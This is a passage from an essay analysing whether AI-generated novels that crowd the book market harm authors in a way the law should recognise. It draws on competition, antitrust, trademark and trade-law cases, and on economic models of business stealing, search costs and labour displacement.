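The masters' lawyer reasonably countered that the law did protect some people from competition, since the owner of an established market could sue someone who set up a rival market nearby. But a market owner held an exclusive right to the trade itself, usually from the Crown or by long custom. The masters relied on a local prior's ancient right to appoint Gloucester's schoolmasters, and Chief Justice Thirning replied that this was a spiritual matter, which his court couldn't try. The Regency novelist falls somewhere between the market owner and the schoolmasters. She holds an exclusive right, and the company copied her book, but her right covers her words and not the business of people who read romances.

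Chief Justice Holt returned to the two schools in 1707, in a case about a duck pond. Samuel Keeble kept the pond with nets for catching wild ducks, and his neighbour fired guns to frighten them away. Holt said in *Keeble v Hickeringhall* that a man may open a second school and draw away the first one's pupils, but he "must not shoot guns at the scholars". The neighbour's lawyers objected that Keeble didn't own the ducks and hadn't said how many he had lost. Holt replied that nobody could count them and that it was enough for Keeble to possess the pond. In another report of the case, *Keeble v Hickeringall*, Holt says Keeble can sue on the same ground as any tradesman whose trade someone has damaged.

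Like the second school in Holt's example, the 10,000 novels draw readers away by offering them something else to read. The company would be interfering if it put the novelist's name on its own books or paid people to post false reviews of hers. A harder case is a company that uploads thousands of books it doesn't expect anyone to buy, in order to push hers off the first page of search results. That looks more like the gunfire in Holt's example than the second school, and it is one version of the Copyright Office's worry that human authors' books will become harder to find. But the Office was mostly describing companies that want to sell what they publish, and Holt's rule permits that even if the volume makes the novelist's books hard to find.

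Holt did not require a count of the lost ducks, but that may not help authors who can't prove how many sales they lost. He was dealing with an act already found to be wrongful, whereas in the fair use dispute, lost sales are part of the evidence for deciding whether the company did anything wrong.

### The bowling centres

Antitrust law, which deals with cartels, monopolies and mergers that weaken competition, has a more exact version of the same idea. When the American bowling boom ended in the early 1960s, many bowling centres couldn't pay for equipment they had bought on credit from Brunswick, one of the two largest manufacturers. Brunswick took over 222 of the failing centres in seven years. Competing centres in three areas sued, arguing that such a large company might drive small ones out of business. But they claimed as damages the profits they would have made if Brunswick had let the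 failing centres close. A jury awarded them about $2.4 million, before the tripling required by statute.

In *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a damages award to bowling centres that had sued Brunswick for taking over failing competitors. The plaintiffs wanted the profits they would have made if those competitors had closed. If the takeovers were illegal, it was because of Brunswick's size, but the plaintiffs would have lost the same money if the failing centres had legally found new loans or a small buyer. The Court held that a plaintiff must prove antitrust injury, a loss that "flows from that which makes defendants' acts unlawful". The plaintiffs were in effect complaining that competition had survived, and the Court repeated its earlier statement that the antitrust laws protect "competition, not competitors".

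Judges can also use this method outside antitrust, removing only the unlawful part of the defendant's conduct and asking whether the loss would still have occurred. If the Regency novelist had already won her case and claimed damages for her 2,000 lost sales, the answer would again depend on whether the company could have licensed the books and built the same generator.

Judge Alsup's remark that the Copyright Act doesn't protect authors against competition resembles the Court's antitrust slogan, but the two laws have different purposes. Congress passed the antitrust laws to keep firms competing, so it would be perverse to compensate a firm for having to compete. Copyright restricts some competition to give authors an income, and Judge Chhabria could say that Congress wanted to prevent the loss of that income.

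A judge also can't apply Brunswick directly to a fair use case. The justices assumed the takeovers were illegal and asked which losses to compensate. A judge considering fair use is still deciding whether the copying was illegal, so she would be assuming the answer if she counted only harm that flowed from the illegality.

Antitrust courts do count some losses caused by low prices. The justices noted in Brunswick that a firm may suffer antitrust injury when a rival sells below cost to drive it out, even though customers benefit at first. In Cargill v. Monfort, the U.S. Supreme Court (1986) held that a plaintiff seeking only an injunction must also show a threat of antitrust injury. The plaintiff, a beef packer, feared that a merger between two larger packers would squeeze its profit margins, and it lost. A company that sells generated romances for a dollar would probably avoid liability too,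 even though the low price would hurt the novelist badly, because another copy of an e-book costs almost nothing to supply, so a dollar is not below cost.

### Reaping another firm's news

In one famous case, American judges held that a company had competed unfairly by selling something nobody owned. The Associated Press was a non-profit association of newspapers that gathered news and telegraphed it to its members. International News Service sold news to about 400 other papers but had trouble getting reports from the First World War because foreign governments had cut it off. It took stories from bulletin boards and early editions of Associated Press papers in the East and wired them west, where the time difference let its customers print them as soon as the Associated Press's members could.

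Copyright could protect the wording of a story but not the news in it. In *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court still upheld an injunction against International News Service. Justice Pitney reasoned that nobody owned the news as against the public, but that it was "quasi property" between two firms whose business was selling it. He wrote that International News Service was trying to "reap where it has not sown". The Associated Press made no profits of its own, so the Court treated it as suing on behalf of its members, much as a writers' guild might want to sue on behalf of novelists who had each lost a little.

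Pitney's harvest metaphor suits the dilution theory, since a company that trains on novels profits from work it didn't pay for. His holding suits it less well, because he distinguished between taking a rival's story and using it as a tip for independent reporting. Both agencies used each other's tips, and he saw nothing wrong with that. International News Service sold the same news that the Associated Press had gathered, whereas the AI company sells stories that the novelists never wrote. If International News Service had studied ten years of Associated Press dispatches to learn how to write good ones, then sent out its own reporters, Pitney's reasoning would not have barred it.

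Justice Brandeis dissented. He agreed that the injustice was obvious, but pointed out that the law often lets people make unearned profits at a rival's expense. A manufacturer who follows a pioneer into a new market benefits from the pioneer's labour, and the law encourages him. Knowledge and ideas, once their author has published them, are generally "free as the air to common use". Brandeis also worried about readers, because most American newspapers got their general news from agencies other than the Associated Press. A judge hearing one lawsuit could not investigate what a new property right would do to those papers, but a legislature could hold inquiries, set limits and create an agency to enforce them.

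Later judges have moved a long way towards Brandeis. In 1938 the Supreme Court gave up the general federal common law on which Pitney had relied, and the doctrine survived only in the law of some states. The federal appeals court in New York then narrowed it further in a dispute over a pager that showed basketball scores during games. Winter (1997), in *NBA v. Motorola, Inc*, limited the claim to "hot news" and required five things:

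1. The plaintiff spends money to gather or produce information.
2. The information loses value quickly.
3. The defendant takes a free ride on the plaintiff's effort.
4. The two compete directly.
5. If others could do the same, the plaintiff would have so little incentive to continue that the product might disappear or get much worse.

The National Basketball Association lost its case against Motorola because Motorola's partner had paid its own staff to follow the games on television or radio and type in the scores. In *Barclays Capital Inc. v. Theflyonthewall.com, Inc.*, Sack (2011) ruled against investment banks that had sued a website for publishing their stock recommendations.

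The Regency novelist meets the fourth requirement and perhaps the fifth. The fifth is close to Chhabria's concern about incentives and, like the Harper & Row rule, requires the judge to imagine many people doing the same thing. She fails the second because a romance set in 1815 doesn't lose its value quickly. Whether the company is free-riding is debatable, since it pays for engineers and computers but didn't pay for the books its model was trained on.

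She would have trouble even without the test, because since 1976 Congress has barred the states from granting rights equivalent to copyright in the kinds of work it covers. As Winter explained, the bar extends to the unprotected parts of a work, so a state can't protect a genre that Congress left open to everyone. According to Sookman (2025), Judge Stein applied the same statute to AI in December 2025 in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, when he dismissed the publisher's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles. An American author therefore can't avoid the argument over fair use by calling the same complaint unfair competition.

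The nearest modern equivalent to International News Service is an AI search engine. CNN alleges in a lawsuit that Perplexity's products fetch its journalism in real time and reproduce it almost word for word, without sending users to CNN's site. *The CNN Perplexity Lawsuit Is Not Just Another AI Copyright Case* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, describes the suit. The Center, a think tank that opposes broad copyright limits on AI, thinks existing copyright law can deal with this. If CNN proves its allegation, it has an ordinary case of direct substitution and doesn't need Pitney's doctrine.

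### False labels and famous names

Justice Holmes supported the injunction in 1918 for a different reason. He thought International News Service had falsely implied that it gathered the news itself. The company could correct this by crediting the Associated Press, and then go on competing.

Holmes's approach would help the novelist if the company credited its 10,000 romances to women it had invented, with names and biographies. An honest label would bring back those of her 2,000 lost readers who wanted a book by a person, but not the others.

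Trademark dilution is also about names, and it has little to do with market dilution. An American trademark owner can normally sue when a name or logo misleads buyers about who made a product. The owner of a famous mark can also sue over a use that makes the mark less distinctive (blurring) or harms its reputation (tarnishment), even if nobody is misled, the products don't compete and the owner can't show lost sales. If there were Rolex shoes, Rolex sweets and Rolex tractors, the name would gradually stop bringing watches to mind.

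Both theories address damage that builds up from many small acts, but trademark dilution adds together what many users do to one mark, while market dilution spreads one generator's effect over thousands of authors. None of the 10,000 romances needs to mention the novelist, and she has no famous mark to protect unless the general public knows her name. Fame is hard to prove even for established publishers. Ziff Davis also accused OpenAI of diluting its marks by attaching them to text Ziff Davis hadn't published, and Sookman reports that the claim survived for only one mark, Mashable.

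Publishers have had more success with claims over ordinary false labels. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) describes a suit against the AI company Cohere. When asked for a particular news article, Cohere's program would often invent one and put the publisher's name on it. The judge let the claims for trademark infringement and false designation of origin go forward. An invented article may copy no protected expression, so on its own it is at most an indirect substitute. The publisher's claim depends on the false use of its name and would disappear if Cohere removed the name.

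### When a whole industry is the victim

Governments most openly add up the losses of competing producers in international trade law. Under World Trade Organization rules, a foreign seller is dumping if it exports a product for less than it normally charges at home. The importing country may add a duty only if its investigators find that the dumped goods caused or threatened "material injury" to the domestic industry that makes a similar product. The investigators look at the industry's sales, profits, prices, market share and jobs, and no producer has to show which of its customers bought the import.

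Anti-dumping rules also address harm from several sources that may each look trivial alone. Investigators normally drop a country that supplies less than 3% of the imports, but not if several such countries together supply more than 7%. A similar rule for generators would stop each developer from arguing that its own books were too small a part of the market to matter. But investigators must not blame dumping for losses with another cause, such as a fall in demand, so they would have to separate the $40 in the earlier example from the $160.

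The Regency example has no obvious counterpart to dumping, because the company charges everyone the same low price and an American company's domestic sales aren't imports. The novelist might also not belong to the injured industry, since publishers are arguably the producers of books. The novelist wouldn't receive any duties either, because they go to the government. A law Congress passed in 2000 paid the duties to the American producers who had supported the complaint, but Congress repealed it after the World Trade Organization ruled against it.

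Safeguards are a closer match for the losses discussed here, because the foreign seller need not have done anything unfair. A government may temporarily restrict imports if an unforeseen surge causes "serious injury" to a domestic industry, a higher standard than material injury. A similar rule for generated novels would treat both romance writers alike, regardless of whose book the developer had copied. It would also cover a generator trained only on Jane Austen. However, a safeguard is meant to give an industry time to adjust, and it normally lasts no more than four years, or eight with an extension. Governments agreed to safeguards partly because they made freer trade easier to accept, not because they thought importers had wronged anyone.

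Unlike a judge in a copyright case, trade officials can also send questionnaires to every large producer, compare years of confidential sales figures and revise a duty later. Brandeis had something like this in mind when he wrote that new rights may need administrative machinery.

### Copyright without fair use

Most countries have no open-ended fair use rule. Their legislatures write specific exceptions to copyright, for purposes such as quotation or private study, and treaties limit what those exceptions can allow. The limit is called the three-step test. It began in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, as a rule about copying, and a World Trade Organization agreement later extended it to copyright owners' other exclusive rights. An exception must:

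1. apply only to certain special cases;
2. not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work;
3. not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

Under its leading interpretation, the second step is less favourable to the dilution theory than it first appears. It seems promising because a novelist normally exploits a novel by selling it to people who want a novel. But in 2000 a World Trade Organization panel considered an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. It held that a conflict arises when uses that copyright would otherwise cover compete with the ways in which owners normally make money from the work. Playing a song in a bar is such a use, and so is copying a novel to train a model. Selling a new romance that copies nothing isn't, because the novelist never had the right to forbid it. The panel's wording therefore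 fits the loss of a training licence fee better than the loss of 2,000 readers.

The panel considered all the uses the law allowed, rather than a songwriter's losses from a single bar. It found that the exemption could cover most American bars and restaurants, which counted heavily against the exemption. A tribunal could likewise consider all the AI training that an exception permits and how that training affects authors generally.

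The third step may leave more room because it refers to the owner's interests, not to exploitation of a particular work, and the word "unreasonably" lets a tribunal consider how large the harm is. The step also allows for payment. The diplomats who adopted the test in 1967 gave the example of photocopying within companies, which might be acceptable if the law required fair remuneration. An author could argue that her legitimate interests include not having her own book used to help replace her. A developer would reply that freedom from lawful competition isn't a legitimate interest in copyright, which is Alsup's argument.

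A German court has considered whether possible competition from AI-generated pictures counts against copying done to assemble training data. European Union law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer), unless the owner has reserved the right. This exception is subject to the three-step test. A photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a non-profit group that had downloaded one of his pictures while assembling a huge public list of images and captions for AI training. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024. It accepted that systems trained with the list might produce pictures that competed with those of human artists, but said that this alone didn't make assembling the list a conflict with his rights. One reason was that nobody could reliably separate lawful from unlawful copying on the basis of technology that had yet to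 develop. An appeals court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025.

That reasoning is weaker against a company that trains a generator and sells 10,000 novels itself, since a judge would no longer have to guess what the copies were for. But it suggests that German judges will look for harm from the copying at issue before they consider later competition. A Munich court found such harm, in the form of direct substitution, in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of nine song lyrics, which users could obtain with simple requests. It also held that the mining exception didn't cover these copies because they do affect the owners' ability to exploit their work.

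The right to opt out is probably more useful to a European novelist than the three-step test. If she properly reserves her rights before a developer copies her book, the general exception for text and data mining doesn't apply, and she doesn't have to prove that AI-generated novels took any of her readers.

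## When extra supply is a loss to society and when it only moves income

A win on the fourth fair use factor, an import-style safeguard or a European opt-out could each protect some of a novelist's income. But others may gain from her loss, so economists ask separately whether society is worse off when her readers switch to competing works.

### Losses that arrive through prices

A pecuniary externality is a loss or gain that one person's conduct causes others only through prices or lost sales. Suppose the Regency novelist sells her e-book for $5, and competition from the company's 10,000 generated romances forces her to cut the price to $4 to keep 18,000 of her 20,000 readers. The cut costs her $18,000 a year, and those readers save the same amount. The other 2,000 switch to $1 generated novels that they like just as well. She loses another $10,000, of which $2,000 goes to the company and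 $8,000 stays with the readers.

Economists usually don't count her $28,000 as a loss to society, because other people gain the same sum. But if a factory's pollution poisons a river, the fishermen lose their catch and nobody else gets the fish. Economists call this kind of harm a technological externality.

Holcombe and Sobel (2001), in *Public Policy Toward Pecuniary Externalities*, argue that markets need pecuniary externalities to work efficiently. A seller whose income falls has a reason to change the product or do something else. They complain that politicians don't distinguish pecuniary from technological externalities, often try to prevent both, and misallocate resources as a result. A rule that protected the novelist merely because she had lost readers would be open to the same complaint.

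The writer's $28,000 loss equals the readers' savings in dollars, but not necessarily in welfare. It may be most of the writer's income, while each reader saves a few dollars. Nobody sells insurance against the collapse of a genre, and when people can't insure themselves, price changes can reduce efficiency as well as move money around. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities* discusses two 2022 papers, by Richard Endörfer and Hayden Wilkinson, which conclude by different routes that such losses are morally problematic. It replies that both arguments fail and that pecuniary externalities should be left alone.

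### Business stealing

The best-known exception concerns the cost of entering a market. Business stealing is the part of a new entrant's sales that comes from existing sellers and not from new demand. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, worked out when it makes entry wasteful. In their model, each firm first decides whether to pay a fixed set-up cost, *K*. Those that pay it then compete. An imaginary planner can choose how many firms enter but can't control their prices. If all firms sell the same product, one more firm changes total welfare by

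*W*′(*N*) = *π* + *N*(*P* − *c*′)(d*q*/d*N*)

where

- *N* is the number of firms, and *W*(*N*) is what buyers' purchases are worth to them minus the cost of supplying them;
- *π* is each firm's profit after paying *K*;
- *P* is the price, and *c*′ is the cost of making one more unit;
- *q* is each firm's output, and d*q*/d*N* is how much that output changes when another firm enters.

The first term is the newcomer's own profit, and the second is the damage to existing firms. With business stealing, d*q*/d*N* is negative, so each of those *N* firms sells a little less. Each unit they no longer sell would have been worth *P* to a buyer and cost only *c*′ to make. The newcomer ignores that loss, so firms keep entering until *π* reaches zero. At that point only the negative second term remains, so the last firms to enter reduced total welfare.

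If price equals marginal cost, the second term is zero and a stolen sale is again only a transfer. But books, especially e-books, sell for far more than the cost of another copy.

In one standard case that Mankiw and Whinston work through, seven firms enter when three would be best, thirteen when five would be best, and twenty-six when eight would be best. By their formula, three firms would sell 75% of what buyers would take at a price equal to cost, and seven sell 87.5%. The extra four firms add a sixth to output but more than double total set-up costs. The net loss is 7.8% of the most the market could be worth. Too few firms can also enter, because a lone seller can't collect everything its product is worth to buyers, but in this kind of market the shortfall is never more than one firm.

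Novels aren't identical, and the result can reverse when buyers value variety. The formula then gains a third term, *G*′(*f* − *f*′*q*), where *f* measures the benefit from one firm's product and *G*′ converts it into money. The term is the difference between what buyers gain from the new product and what they pay for it. The newcomer can't collect that difference, so it has too little reason to enter. Under a common description of demand that the economist Michael Spence used in 1976, this effect always outweighs business stealing and too few firms enter. Mankiw and Whinston give another description for which business stealing is always the larger effect. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, add that too few firms always enter when newcomers bring their rivals more business, as a hit Regency romance might do by attracting new readers to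 the genre.

The formula suggests that the ten-thousandth generated romance adds little if it closely resembles the others, while a generated novel in a language with few living novelists might add a great deal. We therefore can't use the formula to determine in general whether a market has too many novels.

Economists can measure the effect in commercial radio because stations compete for a limited audience and listeners pay nothing. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (Berry and Waldfogel, 1999) estimated that free entry cost stations and advertisers 45% of the industry's revenue. *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2016) allowed for differences between stations and still found that a planner who considered only the welfare of stations and advertisers would close 50–60% of the stations in most formats.

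Those figures leave out the value of programming to listeners. In the 1999 estimates, the existing number of stations would be right if extra programming was worth about three times as much to listeners as extra listeners were to advertisers. The working paper behind that study, Berry and Waldfogel (1996), put the value to advertisers at 4.5 cents per listener per hour, so the apparent waste would vanish if listeners valued additional programming at about 14 cents an hour. A similar calculation for generated novels would need to include their value to readers, which an author's lost sales don't measure.

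### When another work costs almost nothing

In Mankiw and Whinston's model, society wastes money on duplicated set-up costs. A hundred surplus human romances that each take $20,000 worth of an author's time waste $2 million, while a hundred surplus generated ones that cost $5 each waste $500. Mankiw and Whinston prove that as the set-up cost *K* approaches zero, the loss from free entry also approaches zero, even though the number of surplus firms may grow without limit. A large number of generated books is therefore not, by itself, evidence of much waste. Anyone who claims that society loses from them needs another reason, such as fewer human works, more time spent searching, or buyers who can't judge quality.

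Their proof requires price to fall towards marginal cost as firms multiply. To show why, they imagine firms that enter freely but fix prices as a cartel. Total sales never change, so one firm would be enough, yet new firms keep entering until set-up costs have used up the whole monopoly profit. However small the set-up cost *K* becomes, half of what the market could be worth is lost. A subscription service that divides a fixed sum among the works people use is closer to this case than ordinary bookselling, where authors can undercut each other.

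### Dividing a fixed sum

Suppose readers spend *R* dollars on *H* human works and *A* generated ones. Let *w* be the appeal of a generated work relative to a human one, so that *w* = 0.25 means it attracts a quarter as much spending. Then each human work earns

*R* / (*H* + *wA*).

With *R* = $1,000,000, *H* = 1,000 and no generated works, each human work earns $1,000. Adding 1,000 generated works with *w* = 0.25 reduces that to $800, since 1,000,000 / 1,250 = 800. Each generated work earns $200. For each human work to earn $1,000 again, total spending would have to rise by 25%, to $1,250,000. More generally, spending must grow by at least a fraction *wA*/*H* for human authors to earn as much per work as before.

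| Generated works | Relative appeal | Income per human work | Growth in spending needed to restore $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | $952 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | $800 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | $800 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | $286 | 250% |

Human authors can lose income even if hardly anyone prefers a particular generated book to theirs, because ten thousand dull works can do as much damage as a thousand better ones. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* similarly attributes the lost revenue in its sales data to volume rather than quality.

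In the basic example, $200,000 moves from human authors to the owners of the generated works. Whether society has lost anything depends on what those owners spent to get it. If each generated work costs $200 to make and publish, people will keep adding them until each earns only $200, which happens at exactly 1,000 works. The whole $200,000 is then spent on producing them. If the cost falls to $20, people will keep adding works until there are 46,000 generated works, each human work earns $80, and producers spend $920,000 on generated works. As long as the sum being divided stays fixed, a lower cost per work increases total spending on production.

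This is an extreme case. If readers pay for each book, prices should fall and the sum won't stay fixed. A single company that owned all the generated works would also stop adding books earlier, because its new books would take readers from its old ones. Some of the $20 may be a fee to a retailer, which is another transfer. Readers also get something from the additional choice. Still, the example shows that business stealing can be harmful even when production costs are near zero, particularly in markets that work like a royalty pool.

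The example also assumes that the number of human works is constant and that the generator doesn't need them. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, use a related formula without either assumption. In their model, people choose how much to create, and the generator becomes a weaker competitor when they create less because it has less human work to learn from. They prove that under certain conditions the competition reaches a single stable balance between human and generated work. That makes complete collapse less likely, but it can still leave human creators with much less than they had before.

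### Whether new media enlarge the market

Spending might grow enough to offset dilution. In *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and 'Market Floods'* (2025), Derek Slater, a technology policy consultant who used to work at Google, and Aram Sinnreich, a communication professor and musician, argue that earlier floods of cheap material often enlarged markets, so courts shouldn't presume harm. They give no figures for income per work before and after each change, so readers can't check their examples exactly against the *wA*/*H* condition. Readers can still ask whether each change brought in new money, how many rival works came with it, and who was paid.

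| New medium | Who gained, in their account | What it shows about the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Printing press | New writers, and readers of the classics | Little, because access to old books doesn't show what living writers earned |
| Paperbacks | Successful authors, who sold paperback rights in existing books | Probably met for those authors |
| Videotape | Film owners, through sales and rentals, and new film-makers | Probably met for the film owners |
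| Synthesizers and drum machines | The music industry, which kept growing | Unclear, because industry revenue doesn't show what the replaced players earned |
| Digital music | Owners of popular catalogues, whose value rose | Perhaps met for famous works, unknown for the rest |

Paperbacks and videotape are their best evidence that existing owners can prosper, but both gave people a new way to pay for works that already existed. *R* rose and much of the increase went to the human works, although some new competitors arrived too. A generator, by contrast, mainly adds to *A*. The Regency novelist earns nothing from a generated romance, so it helps her only if it brings new readers into the genre who then buy her books. Readers might start with dollar romances and move on to hers, but the history of paperbacks doesn't show that they will.

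Digital music is the closest precedent, because cheap tools brought in a vast number of competing works. Slater and Sinnreich cite an estimate by Will Page, Spotify's former chief economist, that musicians now release more music in a day than they did in all of 1989. The yearly supply has therefore grown at least 365-fold. With only 25% more spending, a recording as appealing as the average 1989 one could earn what it did then only if the average added recording had less than 1/1,400 of its appeal. That could be true, since many recordings find almost no listeners, so a large number of new works is not enough to infer large losses.

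Slater and Sinnreich's evidence that older music held its value is narrower, because it rests on the high prices investors pay for the catalogues of famous acts such as the Red Hot Chili Peppers. These acts resemble Agatha Christie more than the unknown novelist Judge Chhabria was worried about. Slater and Sinnreich argue that harm should not be presumed because the effects on particular artists may vary. For the same reason, it should not be presumed that a growing market compensates the people who lose readers.

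In *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, edited by Lutes (2025), economists convened by the Copyright Office report that piracy helped cut recorded-music revenue in half during digitisation. This episode badly fails the income condition, but musicians kept releasing new music, probably because digital tools had also made it much cheaper to record, distribute and promote.

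### What authors do when they earn less

The experience of digital music matters because copyright exists to get works made. The economists in Lutes's volume start from the fact that a novel is expensive to write and cheap to copy. Without legal protection, copiers would push its price down to the cost of a copy, and the author might never recover the cost of writing it. Copyright lets her charge more, but higher prices also keep out some readers and later creators. The economists therefore conclude that paying creators more than it takes to get the best amount of new work is inefficient. The U.S. Copyright Office takes no position on the volume's ideas.

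The Phoenix Center (2025), a research group that filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, says that copyright should let creators, on average, recover the opportunity cost of their work, meaning what they gave up to do it. But it measures a work's value by adding up its revenue from every market, so any lost revenue reduces that value, even if the creator still recovers the opportunity cost. If an author would write the same novel for $800 as for $1,000, losing the $200 reduces the value of her copyright but does not affect what gets written.

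Pirating a finished novel also moves money from the author to a reader, and it may reach people who would never have bought the book. The economic case against piracy depends mostly on the books that authors won't write later, so calling market dilution a pecuniary externality doesn't by itself distinguish it from piracy. If piracy drives novelists to quit, pirates run out of new novels to copy, whereas a generator that drives them out can still produce new ones. How much readers then miss the human novels depends on how good the generated substitutes are.

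In the earlier example, suppose that 600 of the 1,000 human works cost their authors $700 each, including the value of their time, and the other 400 cost $900. When income falls to $800 per work, authors in the second group start to quit. Each departure raises the income of those who remain, so authors stop leaving when a human work earns $900 again, at about 861 human works. About 139 works disappear, far fewer than the 400 that would lose money at $800.

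The 139 missing works are a loss to society if each would have given readers more than $900 worth of enjoyment beyond what they now get from the remaining books. The threshold is $900 because their authors can spend the time each work would have taken on something else worth that much. Human authors also take readers from each other, so a genre full of nearly identical romances may have had too many books even before AI generators existed.

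Authors can reasonably reply that nobody knows in advance which books readers will miss. Lutes's volume explains that when success is unpredictable, some of the extra works that cheaper production makes possible will be hits. By the same reasoning, if income falls and authors leave for reasons unrelated to talent, the missing 139 will include good books, and perhaps one that would have started a new genre. The volume also warns that cheap, formulaic generated works could crowd out riskier experiments, though it acknowledges that AI might make experiments cheaper too.

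*Market Design for AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by modeling creators who deal with an AI company. Because the company prefers representative material, the market weakens the incentives of original creators more than those of creators who follow common trends. This "originality penalty" is a theoretical result, but it suggests that counting how many human works disappear could understate the loss.

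Evidence about what creators produce is more useful here than evidence about what they earn. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a report for the European Parliament, says that creators produced less after learning that AI companies were training on their work. The incentive argument predicts this kind of response, but the creators may have been objecting to the copying rather than reacting to lost sales. The report also describes a study by Goldberg and Lam of an art platform where AI-generated images drove out weaker human creators while variety, quality and sales increased. Buyers apparently gained, although some human artists lost.

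Peukert argues that policy should pay for new works because AI systems need fresh human material to stay valuable, and that copyright isn't insurance for income from existing works. On this view, the Regency novelist's lost 2,000 sales matter less than whether she writes another book. Slater and Sinnreich criticise Chhabria for taking too commercial a view of artists' motives, and point out that some writers will carry on for almost nothing. But a novelist who has to take a full-time job may write fewer books even if she loves writing them. Publishers, who pay for editing and promotion, are likely to respond more to money than authors do.

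Judge Chhabria was right that generated novels can discourage a writer as much as piracy does, but he didn't show how many writers would stop or what readers would lose if they did. The fourth fair use factor doesn't require this, since the statute refers to the market for the copied work, not the total welfare of society. But because he relied on the purpose of copyright, he had a reason to consider both questions.

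### Time spent searching and hidden quality

Generated works can also cause losses even if they drive out no human authors. If 18,000 readers each spend ten extra minutes finding the Regency novel among the generated ones, they lose 3,000 hours in total. Nobody receives those hours, so this is closer to a loss to society, like the poisoned river, than to a transfer of income, like the novelist's price cut.

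Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, include such a cost in a model of the whole market. They write a buyer's benefit as

*θq* − *p* − *β* ln(1 + *ηD*)

where *q* is now the quality of a work, *θ* is how much the buyer cares about quality, *p* is the price and *D* is the volume of generated content. The last term is the burden of sorting through that content. The number *β* measures how sensitive buyers are to it, and *η* sets the scale. Every buyer bears this burden, including those who want only human work. If *β* is large enough, cheaper AI production makes society worse off even though prices fall.

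In Zhang and Zhang's simulations, more AI content always raised welfare when *β* was 0.5. At higher values, welfare rose at first and then fell, and at 2.5 or more it dropped sharply. Zhang and Zhang chose these values rather than estimating them from real shoppers' behavior, so the model shows that such a loss is possible but not how large it is. Better search tools could reduce the loss. Even a large loss would support the dilution theory only in part, because a generator trained only on public-domain and licensed novels could clutter a bookshop just as badly. Zhang and Zhang think policy should focus on the volume of output rather than on copyright in the training data.

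When buyers can't judge quality before paying, poor generated books can reduce total sales. Suppose a reader would get $8 worth of enjoyment from a good human romance and $1 from a poor generated one, but both cost $5 and she can't tell them apart. If a quarter of the books on offer are generated, a random purchase is worth $6.25 to her on average, and she buys. If half are, it is worth $4.50, and she doesn't buy. The human author loses a sale that no other seller gains, and the reader misses a book she would have valued at more than its price. Lutes's volume makes a similar point that people who associate generated material with a real publisher may become less willing to pay for the original.

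Slater and Sinnreich expect that if generated work is poor, human work will become more valuable because it will be scarcer. They may be right where buyers can recognise human work. Samples, reviews and familiar names help buyers do this, but a first-time novelist has few reviews and isn't well known.

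## Displaced workers who own no copyright

Unlike a novelist who owns her novel, many people who write, translate or draw for a living sell their work by the job, and the client gets the copyright. If clients switch to an AI generator, these workers lose income but have no copyright claim. Even if a court fully accepted the dilution theory, any damages would go to the copyright owners.

### Harm to works and harm to workers

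On Upwork, a large freelancing website, ownership of the work normally passes to the client. A reply in a forum discussion started by Frank Z (2016) quotes Upwork's user agreement, which makes finished work the client's "sole and exclusive property" once the freelancer has received full payment. The agreement also treats the client as the author. These standard terms apply unless the freelancer and client agree on different ones, according to a reply in another discussion, started by Ryan H (2017). Employees usually don't own the copyright in their work either, because American law treats the employer as the author of what they write or draw as part of the job.

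Suppose a copywriter has written 400 product descriptions for a kitchenware shop. A developer copies them from the shop's website to train a generator, and the shop then uses the generator to write the next 400. The shop owns the text, so only it can sue the developer, and the copywriter who lost the income has no claim. But the shop would struggle to show that it lost money, because using the generator saved it money.

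An illustrator who keeps her copyrights is better off, as the photographer Lynn Goldsmith was in the Warhol case. But she can sue only over pictures she has already made. If a client generates a new picture instead of hiring her, she loses the fee for a picture she never made. To claim this loss as market dilution, she would have to argue that the market for her old pictures includes new commissions.

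The reverse can happen too. A company that owns a dead songwriter's catalogue may lose royalties to generated songs without anybody losing a job.

### How a machine changes the demand for labour

Economists often analyse lost work with a model developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. It divides production into tasks, some done by people and some by machines. A new technology can then affect workers in three ways:

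1. Displacement: a machine takes over a task, so people do a smaller share of all tasks.
2. Productivity: the task becomes cheaper, so firms produce more and need more people for the tasks machines can't do.
3. Reinstatement: new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

Whether automation reduces the total demand for labour depends on how much money it saves. In a simple version of the model, buyers spend the same amount on every task. Before any new tasks appear, the proportional change in labour demand is then approximately

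*a* × [ln(*h*/*m*) − 1/*s*]

where

- *a* is the fraction of all tasks that firms newly automate;
- *h* is the cost of having a person do one of those tasks, and *m* is the cost of using a machine;
- *s* is the share of all tasks that people did beforehand.

The first term in the brackets is the productivity effect and the second is displacement. Labour demand falls if ln(*h*/*m*) is less than 1/*s*. Suppose people do half of all tasks and firms automate another 1% of all tasks. If the machine costs half as much as a person, productivity adds about 0.7% to labour demand and displacement removes 2%, so demand falls by about 1.3%. Demand would stay the same if the machine cost about 13.5% as much as a person.

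A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies, because they are good enough to replace people but save too little to create much work elsewhere. However, the model measures labour demand across the whole economy. If a generator replaces $1 million of copywriters' work and the savings create $1 million of work for electricians, total demand hasn't changed, but the copywriters are still worse off.

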